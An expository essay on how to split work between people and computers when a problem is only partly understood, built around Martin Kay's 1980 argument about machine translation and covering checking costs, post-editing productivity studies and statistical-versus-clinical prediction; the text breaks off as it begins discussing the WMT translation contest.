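# Dividing work between people and computers when a problem is only partly understood

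## What does it mean for a problem to be partly understood?

A translator might have to put this French sentence into English: *Puisqu'un locuteur natif construit le dictionnaire, il n'a besoin que de peu de contexte pour lever les ambiguïtés.* The translation is "Since a native speaker is building the dictionary, he (or it) needs only a little context to resolve ambiguities." The word *il* can mean "he" or "it", and grammar does not settle which, because the French words for "speaker" and "dictionary" are both masculine. Most readers will choose "he", because being a native speaker is a good reason for needing little context. If the sentence began "since the program builds the dictionary from the text", *il* would become "it". A computer can look up the words by an exact procedure, but nobody has fully stated how a reader chooses the pronoun.

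A problem is partly understood when people can specify some of its steps or cases exactly but leave the rest to judgement that nobody can fully state. Translation, medical diagnosis and scientific research are examples. Anyone who uses a computer for such work has to decide which parts to give to the program and which to a person, and whether a program that is incomplete or sometimes wrong is worth having.

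*The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (Kay, 1980) used a version of the pronoun example to argue against the machine translation of the time. Of the example's two steps, look-up is much better understood than pronoun choice. We can write down a procedure for look-up and calculate how much work it takes. If the dictionary has *m* entries and the text has *n* words, searching from the top of the dictionary takes about *m*/2 comparisons per word, so the total work grows with *mn*. Binary search, which halves an ordered list at every comparison, reduces this to about *n* log *m*. A good hashing scheme, which computes an entry's location from the word itself, makes the work proportional to *n*, whatever the size of the dictionary. All these methods find the same entries. The rules for getting from an inflected form such as *construit* to its heading, *construire*, are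 less simple, but linguists understand them well too.

Designers had only rules of thumb for translating the pronoun *il*. It usually means "it" in *il est possible que* ("it is possible that"), but probably means "he" in *il est convaincu que* ("he is convinced that"). Designers stored such contexts in long lists, and each new entry helped slightly less than the one before. Kay thought it entirely possible that some program would translate both of his example sentences correctly, but almost inconceivable that one would do so for the right reasons.

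### Well-structured, ill-structured and semi-structured

Seven years earlier Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what makes a problem fit for a program in the first place. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
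2. The starting point, the goal and every situation in between have a place in some "problem space", a representation of all the states the solver might reach or consider.
3. That space also represents the moves from one state to another, both the legal ones and those the solver might merely think about.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem also fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy.
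6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem lacks definition in some respect. The category includes every problem that is not well structured, and Simon compared it to UFOs, which people also define by what they are not.

He then examined the best candidates for a perfectly well-structured problem and found that none qualified. In formal logic, a mechanical checker can test any proposed proof, but a person looking for a proof may borrow an analogy from another theorem or reason about the notation from outside it. If somebody has to list all such resources in advance, theorem proving fails the fourth condition. Chess has a "best move" in principle, but no program of the time could compute it. Programs maximised an approximate score instead, and every reply by the opponent set them a new problem. What is practicable also depends on the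 solver. The mechanical provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, whereas AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Simon concluded that there is "no real boundary" between the two classes. Most problems are ill structured at first, and people give them structure while preparing them for a solver. His most persuasive example is an old account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords described in general terms the speed, armour and guns they wanted, and about fourteen departments then worked on the details. Each department had a fairly well-defined task, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions.

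This makes partial automation look feasible, since a program could take over any piece that has become well defined. But somebody has to judge where to divide the task, and the pieces interact. In the same account, the departments' requirements turned out, late in the design, to overlap, and it took round-table conferences to find a compromise. Interaction is a serious problem in translation because, as Kay pointed out, no competent translator chooses a translation for a pronoun, or any other word, in isolation.

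If problems do not sort into two classes, one can instead classify ways of working on them, as *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) does. Kaliardos and Hansman were aeronautical engineers at MIT, interested in function allocation, or how designers divide work between people and machines. They call a process Structured if it reduces to well-defined rules and Unstructured if it does not. Their test is whether someone could write the process as a traditional computer algorithm. A semi-Structured process contains both kinds of sub-process, interacting in a known way. The standard example is an aircraft under autopilot. The automation moves the control surfaces by explicit rules, many times faster than a pilot would, while the pilot sets the targets and watches for trouble in ways that nobody can completely write down.

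A process can be Structured even if its result is unpredictable, as with a coin toss, which follows an exact rule. An Unstructured process can also become Structured as people analyse it. Computers can carry out Unstructured processes too. Kaliardos and Hansman counted neural networks as automated Unstructured processes, because a network adjusts itself to examples and its designer never spells out the rules it ends up with. They considered such systems uncommon in 1999, but today's language models are neural networks, so this classification now covers a great deal of ordinary software.

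A partly understood problem, in these terms, is one for which people can make only part of the process Structured. Prompts for language models sometimes show where that part meets the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for translating English pronouns into French. The model is to identify the pronoun, check how the French text translates its referent, and choose the French pronoun accordingly. Once the model has the referent, the choice is close to mechanical. But the prompt gives no rule for finding the referent, only the instruction to resolve references "correctly using the context".

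### Why a problem resists programming

People can be unable to write a program because the goal is unclear, because nobody knows a workable method, or because the people who can do the work cannot explain how they do it. These obstacles are easy to confuse, but they require different kinds of help.

Simon uses house design as an example of a problem with an unclear goal. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which is far too little to test a design against. The other requirements emerge during the work. For example, thinking about a heating system raises questions about the winter temperature and the insulation of the walls. A faster computer would not remove the difficulty, because nobody can tell it at the outset what to search for.

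Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another is a problem with a clear goal but no known fast method. Anyone can verify a proposed group by checking its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. Even among 1,000 users, there are more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

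The remaining obstacle is tacit knowledge, which medical diagnosis illustrates. Michael Polanyi, who coined the term, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to students until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside. Students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A teacher can point to examples, but the pupil has to discover what the teacher sees and cannot put into words.

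Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people rely on many small clues while attending to the whole that the clues make up. They know the clues only through what the clues contribute to that whole. Focusing on the clues themselves interrupts the performance, as when a pianist starts to think about individual fingers.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) also held a stronger thesis, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even an explicit rule needs someone who understands how to apply it. For example, to correct a tilt of angle *α* at speed *v*, a cyclist must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, but memorizing this formula does not enable anyone to stay upright. Yet a physicist can state the rule even though the cyclist can't, and a machine that measured speed and tilt might well steer by it. So tacit knowledge makes it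 hard to write a program by asking experts for their rules, but it need not obstruct analysis from outside or training on examples. Even if the stronger thesis is true, it is of little help in dividing up work, because it applies as much to looking up words in a dictionary, which computers do well, as to diagnosis.

Choosing the pronoun combines two of these obstacles. Linguists had no general method for it, and readers who do it effortlessly cannot explain how. The goal is clearer. Kay considered the criteria of success in translation "remarkably well defined", despite their problems. The kind of obstacle affects how people can tell whether a program's answer is right. A mechanical check is enough for the group of friends, but an X-ray reading may need a second expert, and the only test of a house may be the client's reaction.

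### Four kinds of partial solution

A program can help with a partly understood problem without solving it. It may do only some of the steps, handle only some of the cases, or be right often but not always. Kay's report describes four kinds of partial solution, which leave very different jobs for the person.

The simplest kind of partial solution does certain steps completely and leaves the rest to the user. For example, a program might reduce each word in a sentence to its dictionary form and fetch the entry. The user can rely on those entries, but translates the sentence without further help.

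Another kind of partial solution deals with whole cases and separates those it can handle from those it cannot. Kay imagined a program that translates pronouns and flags every doubtful one for a proofreader. If the program flags all the doubtful cases, and a high proportion of pronouns are unflagged and correct, the proofreader only has to check the flagged ones, which clearly saves work.

Without the flags, the program is usually right but gives no sign of when it is wrong. Kay imagined a program that translates 90% of pronouns correctly. Someone who needs a reliable text would have to check every pronoun, and Kay argued that this checking takes more work than making the corrections. Accuracy, the share of cases a program gets right, doesn't show whether the program has such flags, so two programs with 90% accuracy can leave their users with very different amounts of work.

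The last kind provides aids and leaves the answer to the person. Kay proposed a "translator's amanuensis", named after a secretary who takes dictation or copies manuscripts. The translator would work on a screen with the original text in an upper window and the translation in a lower one. Pointing at a word would bring up its dictionary entry. A translator unsure of a technical term could put a provisional version in special brackets, and later change every linked occurrence by changing one. In this basic form, the device makes no decisions about meaning. Kay said that it did not exist and probably never would, and that he had invented the details to illustrate an approach.

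### Martin Kay and his 1980 report

Kay was studying modern and medieval languages at Cambridge in 1958 when idle speculation about automating translation led him to the Cambridge Language Research Unit, according to *Martin Kay*, by his colleagues Kaplan and Uszkoreit (2022). He spent more than a decade at the RAND Corporation in California, where he developed the first chart parser, an efficient method for working out the grammatical structure of sentences. In 1974 he joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and from 1985 he divided his time between Xerox and Stanford University. He died on 7 August 2021, as the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) announced in *Vale Martin Kay*. He was an insider in the field, and translation by computer was a central theme of his work throughout his career.

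Xerox issued the report in October 1980, and it circulated among researchers before a journal printed it in 1997. The same volume included a sequel, *It's still the proper place*, in which Kay returned to the question by discussing Verbmobil, a translation project that the German research ministry set up in 1992.

Kay's 1980 paper bases its central claim on a distinction between science and engineering. A scientist may properly set a computer to work on a problem nobody understands, because the program's failures show where understanding is lacking. Someone who has to deliver translations gets no such benefit. Kay wrote that "engineering pays heavily for the very failures that science can best profit from". He therefore argued that computer scientists and linguists should refuse to offer practical solutions to problems they only dimly understand. They should automate what they can already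 do reliably and go on from there in short steps. His example of what to avoid was an American government office where a computer produced garbled translations, which people corrected with coloured pencils and then typed up by hand. The office had automated only the step it understood least in a long process, while the people making the corrections lacked even simple editing tools.

Kay accepted machine translation as a distant goal, and expected the amanuensis to take over more of the translating as its users learnt to trust it. But he ruled out building a practical service on guesswork, arguing that where there is no adequate science, there is unlikely to be adequate engineering. This link between understanding and reliability is plausible but not logically necessary, since Polanyi's cyclist seldom falls off despite having no theory of balance. Kay's second argument does not depend on any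 theory of language, only on how much work it takes a person to find a program's mistakes.

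## Is a program that is usually right worth using?

Kay argued that a translation program that is usually right is worth little if nothing shows which of its translations are wrong. He was answering what he called the "statistical defense" of machine translation. The defense is that, although linguists are very good at inventing sentences that no program could translate, such sentences don't come up often, so a program that gets the ordinary ones right will be good enough.

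In Kay's example, a program translates 90% of pronouns correctly, but a proofreader still has to check all of them. Finding a pronoun and working out whether its translation is right takes much longer than typing "it" over "he", so the proofreader has almost as much work when the program is right 99% of the time as when it is right 50% of the time. Kay concluded that a program that falls at all short of the acceptable standard "might as well fail grossly".

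Kay also considered that perhaps 10% of pronouns occur where a mistake does no harm. He argued that this would help only if those were the very pronouns the program got wrong, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever show that.

### Seven decisions at 90%

Translating a single sentence requires many decisions that are about as hard as choosing a pronoun. If a program has a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all seven right in a passage with seven such decisions is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. More than half of such passages would then contain a mistake.

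Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because rare words and tangled syntax make every decision about a sentence harder, and because one mistake can cause another. With 90% accuracy per decision, the share of passages without errors could be anywhere from 30%, if no two errors fell in the same passage, to 90%, if every decision was wrong in any passage that contained an error. The estimate of 48% is a reasonable guess within that range.

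Kay presented this calculation as a further problem for machine translation, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that accuracy hardly matters. At 99% accuracy per decision, the chance of getting all seven right is 93%, nearly double the chance at 90%. That matters a lot to anyone who throws out each faulty passage and translates it again. Accuracy makes little difference only if mistakes are quick to correct once found, as they are with pronouns.

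### What does checking cost?

Suppose a program gets a fraction *p* of items right, and a person takes time *c* to check one item, *f* to correct a wrong one, and *h* to do one by hand. Using the program and checking everything takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*f* per item on average, so the program saves time if this is less than *h*. The table gives the total time for 100 items when each check takes 20 seconds.

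| Accuracy | Total if a correction takes 5 seconds | Total if a correction takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,005 seconds | 2,060 seconds |
| 90% | 2,050 seconds | 2,600 seconds |
| 50% | 2,250 seconds | 5,000 seconds |

When corrections are quick, Kay is right that greater accuracy helps little, since going from 50% to 99% reduces the work by only 11%. But the program can still be worth using. If doing an item by hand takes 60 seconds, 100 items take 6,000 seconds, and even the program that is wrong half the time saves more than 60% of that. Kay wrote that one must judge a translation system over all its components, human and mechanical. By that standard, the relevant comparison, which he didn't make, is with a translator working alone.

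Kay's example makes his argument look more general than it is. To check whether "he" is right, a proofreader has to work out what *il* refers to, which is almost all the work of translating it. Suppose a pronoun takes 20 seconds to check, 21 to translate by hand and 5 to correct if the program got it wrong. Over 100 pronouns, the program saves 95 seconds at 99% accuracy and 50 at 90%, but wastes 150 at 50%. Kay's pessimism is about right here, but it is much less convincing for a whole paragraph, where the translator also has to find the words, put them in order and type them.

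Accuracy matters much more if a wrong answer means starting again. Then *f* equals *h*, and the program saves time only if *c*/*h*, the time for a check as a share of the time for doing the work by hand, is less than *p*, the program's accuracy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of formula to 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Since 109 is 27% of 404, a model had to succeed on at least 27% of the tasks to save any time.

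An attempt counted as a success if an expert grader preferred the model's work to a human professional's. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried it first and then redid the failures would work at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, for a speed of 1.12. Asking the model to try again until it succeeded raised the expert's speed with GPT-5 to 1.39 but lowered it with GPT-4o to 0.46, because the expert has to review every attempt. These figures probably understate how useful the models are, and both models are now old. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and work like that rarely needs redoing from scratch.

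Even if every draft from a model were perfect, experts who reviewed them all would still need time to do so. Using the same data, Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5 could make these experts at most 3.56 times as fast. OpenAI's figure of "roughly 100x faster", from its announcement of the benchmark, counts only the time the model takes.

To get past this limit, people have to spend less effort on checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes work that a machine can check from work that it can't. A person has to review standard reports, for example, and the human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work, as in Kay's argument. But if a machine can do the checking, even a very inaccurate program may be useful. A program that looked for 300 mutual friends and failed 99 times in 100 would be valuable, because a computer could reject the failures without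 anyone having to look at them.

The formula treats *c* as the cost of a perfect check, but in practice people miss some errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models a cost that rises more and more steeply as the check becomes more thorough, because a quick look catches the obvious errors, but finding the others may require an independent calculation or a specialist.

The formula also treats work done by hand as finished, which it often isn't. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in drafts by human translators. Many of those changes may have been matters of taste, but a publisher who pays for a second reader anyway should include that reader's time in *h*. If the 21-second pronoun also gets a 20-second check, doing it by hand takes 41 seconds, and a machine draft with one check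 takes about half as long. This seems to me the most serious problem with Kay's argument, even on his own example, though it assumes that one check is enough for the machine's draft.

### When an error does little harm

Kay's argument assumes a reader who needs a reliable translation, and many readers don't. Let *L* be the loss from an error that nobody corrects. The average loss is (1 − *p*)*L* if an item is left unchecked and *c* + (1 − *p*)*f* if it is checked. Skipping the check is therefore better whenever (1 − *p*)(*L* − *f*) is less than *c*.

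Someone who reads a foreign news page for its gist might lose ten seconds to confusion over a wrong pronoun. At 90% accuracy, checking each pronoun would take 20 seconds and save an average of 0.1 × (10 − 5), or half a second. Even at 50% accuracy, it would save only 2.5 seconds. A reader who doesn't know the language couldn't do the check, and would have to hire a translator to get anything better.

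A wrong word in a drug leaflet's dosage instructions could put a patient in hospital. Suppose we count such an error as a loss of 1,000 hours of work, or 3.6 million seconds. At 99.9% accuracy, the expected loss is an hour per item, so a 20-second check is clearly worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile only if the program made fewer than about one error in 180,000 items.

Mitchell writes in *Whether Something Works* that machine translation developers who turned to statistical methods in the early 1990s expected users to train themselves to work with "crummy" output.

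Accuracy also matters under the rule for skipping checks in a way that it doesn't in Kay's argument, because a program that becomes accurate enough needs no checking. In an example of Lijo's, a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but ten hours to fix if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, so a program that is wrong 2% of the time needs checking but one that is wrong 0.5% of the time does not.

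To use the rule, though, someone has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that a program is below that threshold. A wrong estimate can lose more time than it saves. In a small experiment, Lijo had one AI model review financial briefs that contained planted errors. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and an uncorrected error as ten hours. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the model had the correct rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it instead that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. By the times in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

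One can also use an experiment to calculate how much harm an error must do before a program stops being worth using. Lijo did this for a trial in which management consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. GPT-4 saved each consultant 11.5 minutes but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work. That is probably true for few consulting clients.

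### What would flags save?

Kay accepted that a program would be useful if it could point out its doubtful cases. Suppose a program with 90% accuracy flags 15 of 100 items, including nine of its ten errors. Checking the 15 takes 300 seconds and correcting the nine takes 45, for a total of 345 seconds, compared with 2,050 seconds to check all 100 and correct all ten errors.

One error remains. To find it, the proofreader would have to check the other 85 items, which takes 1,700 seconds, plus five for the correction. Checking only the flagged items is therefore better if an uncorrected error does less harm than losing 1,705 seconds, or about 28 minutes, of the proofreader's time. This is the case for the news page but not for the leaflet.

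The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show whether programs can supply flags that good. *The Checking Problem* (2026) provides measurements for AI tools for regulated firms. When a tool gave no sign of its confidence, reviewers had to check 100% of its output, as Kay said. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence reduced this to 49%, and errors stayed within the chosen limit in 17 of 20 configurations. According to the paper, the work should not be estimated as if reviewers already knew which outputs were wrong, because such estimates were too low by a factor of about 2.7.

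Flags save time only if people leave the unflagged items alone. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators worked no faster with flagged drafts than with plain ones. However, they corrected more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, about 90% with flags and 62.5% without.

### How fast is post-editing in practice?

Checking and correcting a machine translation, known as post-editing, usually takes translators less time than translating by hand, and this was already true before today's language models. *Time Is Effort* (2025) cites studies from 2009, 2010 and 2013 in which post-editing made translators more productive. In a 2018 experiment with a novel, translators averaged 503 words per hour by hand and 685 when post-editing. In a 2019 study of banking and finance texts, post-editing raised the rate from 585 words per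 hour to 934 for German into French, but only from 453 to 495 for German into Italian.

These figures come from *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), which also contains by far the largest set of measurements. Terribile analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or revised for one agency between January 2019 and mid-2021. On average, post-editors completed 66% more words per hour, which means they spent about 40% less time per word. Post-editing was 130% faster from English into French but 7% slower from English into Swedish. From English into Polish it looked 18% faster, but it was 4% slower once Terribile removed the extreme values.

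The agency tended to give post-editors well-structured, repetitive texts, so some of the gain may be because those texts were easier. Its software also didn't count pauses of more than two minutes, including time translators spent on research. But the time post-editors saved doesn't seem to have been lost later. A second linguist revised every translation, and revision was 38% faster for the post-edited ones. Terribile suggests that the texts may have been better or easier, but also that revisers may have taken less care over them.

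Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, avoided selection bias by randomly assigning 300 professional translators to work alone or with one of 13 language models. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The average task took 601 seconds without a model and 414 with one, or 31% less time, and the grades were no worse.

The experiment also suggests that the quality of the program matters. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time and got better grades. If Kay were right that accuracy makes no real difference to the work, one would expect a smaller effect. Most of the benefit went to translators who had been slower on a first task without AI. Their time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

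A much smaller study of literary translation found a similar pattern. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four professionals translate parts of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. Translating from scratch took 116 minutes in total. Correcting machine drafts took 64 minutes with GPT-4, 87 with a small Mistral model the researchers had trained on literary translations, and 120 with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 drafts saved nearly half the time and the GPT-3.5 drafts saved none, although the two scored about equally on automatic measures of translation quality.

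The GPT-3.5 drafts even needed slightly fewer edits than the GPT-4 drafts, by a standard measure of how much of the text changes. Terribile likewise found no strong correlation between the amount of editing and speed. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 study, with 30 professionals and 13 translation engines, which found that the relationship between draft quality and productivity was more complicated than earlier work had suggested. Kay would not have been surprised that counting corrections is a poor way to measure the work. Translators also spend time reading sentences that need no change and deciding how to fix the ones that do.

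Reading probably makes up a growing share of the work as drafts improve. None of the comparisons above with translating from scratch used a 2026 model. Newer models presumably leave less to correct, but the work can't fall below *c* as long as somebody checks every sentence.

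## Can a program work well on a problem nobody understands?

Kay thought a program was unlikely to work well on a problem nobody understands. Linguists had no theory of how readers work out what a pronoun refers to, and he doubted that a software company had found one, since anyone who had would have claimed the credit. A program could therefore use only rules of thumb. He also argued from computer science that to translate is to express in one language what one has understood in another, so a program that involves no understanding of any kind can only be a collection of makeshift solutions.

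A makeshift method can produce the right answer, but Kay wanted answers that are right for the right reasons. Suppose a program always translates *il est convaincu que* as "he is convinced that". This works if the previous sentence is about a man, but not if it is about a committee (*le comité*), which in English is usually "it". A translator who works out what *il* refers to will get both right. Engineers need to know why an answer is right so that they can tell which other cases will come out right. If a program translates one sentence correctly by a rule of thumb, we learn little about how it will handle the next.

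Kay also expected makeshifts to be hard to improve, because a long list of special cases is neither "perspicuous" nor robust. He wanted a program to be perspicuous so that its designer always knows what each part contributes, and robust enough that the designer can change it without breaking it.

All this makes failure likely but not certain, so a few counterexamples don't refute Kay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had no theory, but they could see that patients got better. This suggests that testing can sometimes replace a theory. Psychologists had begun collecting evidence on how often it can long before Kay wrote, though they were studying how to predict human behaviour.

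### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared two ways of combining facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts them into a formula or table derived from past cases. The studies predicted outcomes such as success in training, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the statistical method was either more accurate than the experts or about as accurate.

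One of these studies, by Theodore Sarbin, compared a formula's predictions of new students' marks at the University of Minnesota with those of counsellors. The formula used only two numbers, the student's school record and the score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both numbers, plus interviews, further tests and a long questionnaire, but their predictions were no better. The formula doesn't explain why some students work hard and others don't.

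Even a crude formula can work, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The usual method, regression, gives each factor the weight that best fits past cases. Dawes instead put all the factors on the same scale and added them up with equal weights. The table shows some of his results as correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

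| What had to be predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Marks of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, who worked from the personality-test profiles of 861 patients. The judges in the last row were the members of the admissions committee that had admitted the students. The formula they were compared with added up three things the committee also knew: undergraduate marks, an entrance-test score and the quality of the student's previous college.

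In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared mechanical predictions with those of experts. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to mechanical prediction when they had information from interviews.

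### Why a crude formula can win

Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer when given the same facts, and people don't. Suppose an expert judges the same cases twice, and her two sets of judgements have a correlation of 0.8. If the inconsistency is random, removing it would multiply her correlation with the outcome by 1/√0.8, or about 1.12, which would raise a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. Dawes reported the same improvement for formulas that imitated the psychologists in the table. The formulas' weights were fitted to the psychologists' judgements, not to the patients' diagnoses, so the formulas did slightly better than the psychologists even though they reproduced any flaws in the psychologists' general policy.

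Adding up several factors also cancels some of the noise in each. A headache during the aptitude test may lower a good student's score, but it is unlikely to have much effect on grades earned over years of school.

The exact weights make little difference if the factors tend to go together. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.5 and the first should get twice the weight of the second. The equal-weight sum still has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal one. Regression can easily produce worse weights than equal ones when there are few past cases, because the weights then fit accidents of the sample. This is probably why the fitted weights did worse than equal weights at Oregon, where there were only 111 students.

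Somebody still has to choose the factors in Dawes's formulas and know that high marks count in a student's favour. That knowledge falls far short of a theory, but it is still knowledge, so the formulas show that useful engineering can rest on very little science, but not that it can do without any.

The formulas also beat experts only at tasks the experts did badly. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variation in the outcome. Ordinary readers get nearly all pronouns right, so a translation program without a theory has to match people at something they do well. Nothing in Meehl's review implies that it could.

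### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to following a formula. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the 90% estimate. Broken legs are so rare that the 750 cases used to build and test the equation may not have included one, but nobody needs statistics about cinema-going with a broken leg, because we know how a broken leg affects people's movements in general.

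Somebody who understands why people go to the cinema or stay at home can deal with a case unlike any in the records. Kay claimed this advantage for being right for the right reasons.

People often overrule a formula because they mistake an ordinary case for an exception. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and someone overrules it in ten. If those ten are no better than a random choice, about eight right answers become wrong and two wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks.

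In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, a statistical rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they could see the rule's answer, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed the rule. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, found something similar at 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

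Human intervention looks better in sales forecasting. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners routinely adjusted a computer's forecast. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm, probably because planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones without a specific reason. A promotion is a broken-leg case because it has a large effect on sales and the computer had no record of it.

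### Translation without a theory

The argument that translation requires understanding is twenty years older than Kay's report. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 became the first full-time researcher in machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was not feasible even in principle. He asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that this "pen" is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A program would need facts about the sizes of things and about everything else people write about, and the ability to draw conclusions from them. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a machine such an encyclopaedia "chimerical".

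In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences came to a similar conclusion on practical grounds. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and more expensive once people had corrected the output. It also found no shortage of translators and no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. The committee preferred to fund linguistics and aids for translators, which is broadly what Kay recommended fourteen years later. American funding for machine translation then mostly ended.

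Around 1990 a group at IBM led by Peter Brown tried a method that used almost no linguistics. They had the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, and treated translation as a problem of probability. By Bayes's theorem, the most probable English sentence *e* for a French sentence *f* is the one with the largest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is how likely the English sentence is to occur, and the second is how likely a translator would be to turn it into this French sentence. A computer can estimate both by counting words and their combinations in large amounts of text. For *il est possible que*, "he is possible that" may score about as well as "it is possible that" on the second factor, since *il* can translate either pronoun. But "he is possible that" hardly ever occurs in English, so the program chooses "it" because of the first factor, without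 representing what the pronoun refers to.

In a 1990 trial with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, Brown's group judged 48% of the program's translations of 73 sentences acceptable. That was no better than many programs with hand-written rules, but the method had more room to improve. Kay had objected that each new entry in a list of contexts helps less than the one before. This is a serious problem if a linguist has to write each entry, but much less serious if a computer can extract millions of them from text overnight.

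From about 2014, neural networks replaced the tables of counts. A network turns a sentence into long lists of numbers and produces the translation from those. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its output resembles translations by people. Google reported in 2016 that its new neural system made 60% fewer errors than its previous one on simple, isolated sentences. After researchers at Microsoft announced in 2018 that their system had reached human parity on Chinese news, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found that professional translators preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences, where a wrong pronoun may look correct without the sentence before it.

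Today's language models take in whole documents. Nobody can say what each of their billions of settings contributes, so the models fail Kay's test of perspicuity, but developers have kept improving them with more text, larger networks and better training. Developers can make progress without perspicuity as long as they can measure whether a change has helped.

Kay was wrong that people must have a theory of translation before they can build a good translator. He may still have been right that good translation involves understanding in some sense, because a network trained on enough text may have acquired something like understanding, including knowledge of the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens. Its designers didn't have to supply that knowledge or know how the network represents it.

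### How good is machine translation now?

The most systematic evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference that runs a translation contest. According to WMT (2026), the contest aims to test systems across a wide range of languages, subjects and types of text, with people as judges. Professional translators usually supply a reference translation, which the judges can assess alongside the machines' entries without assuming it is correct.

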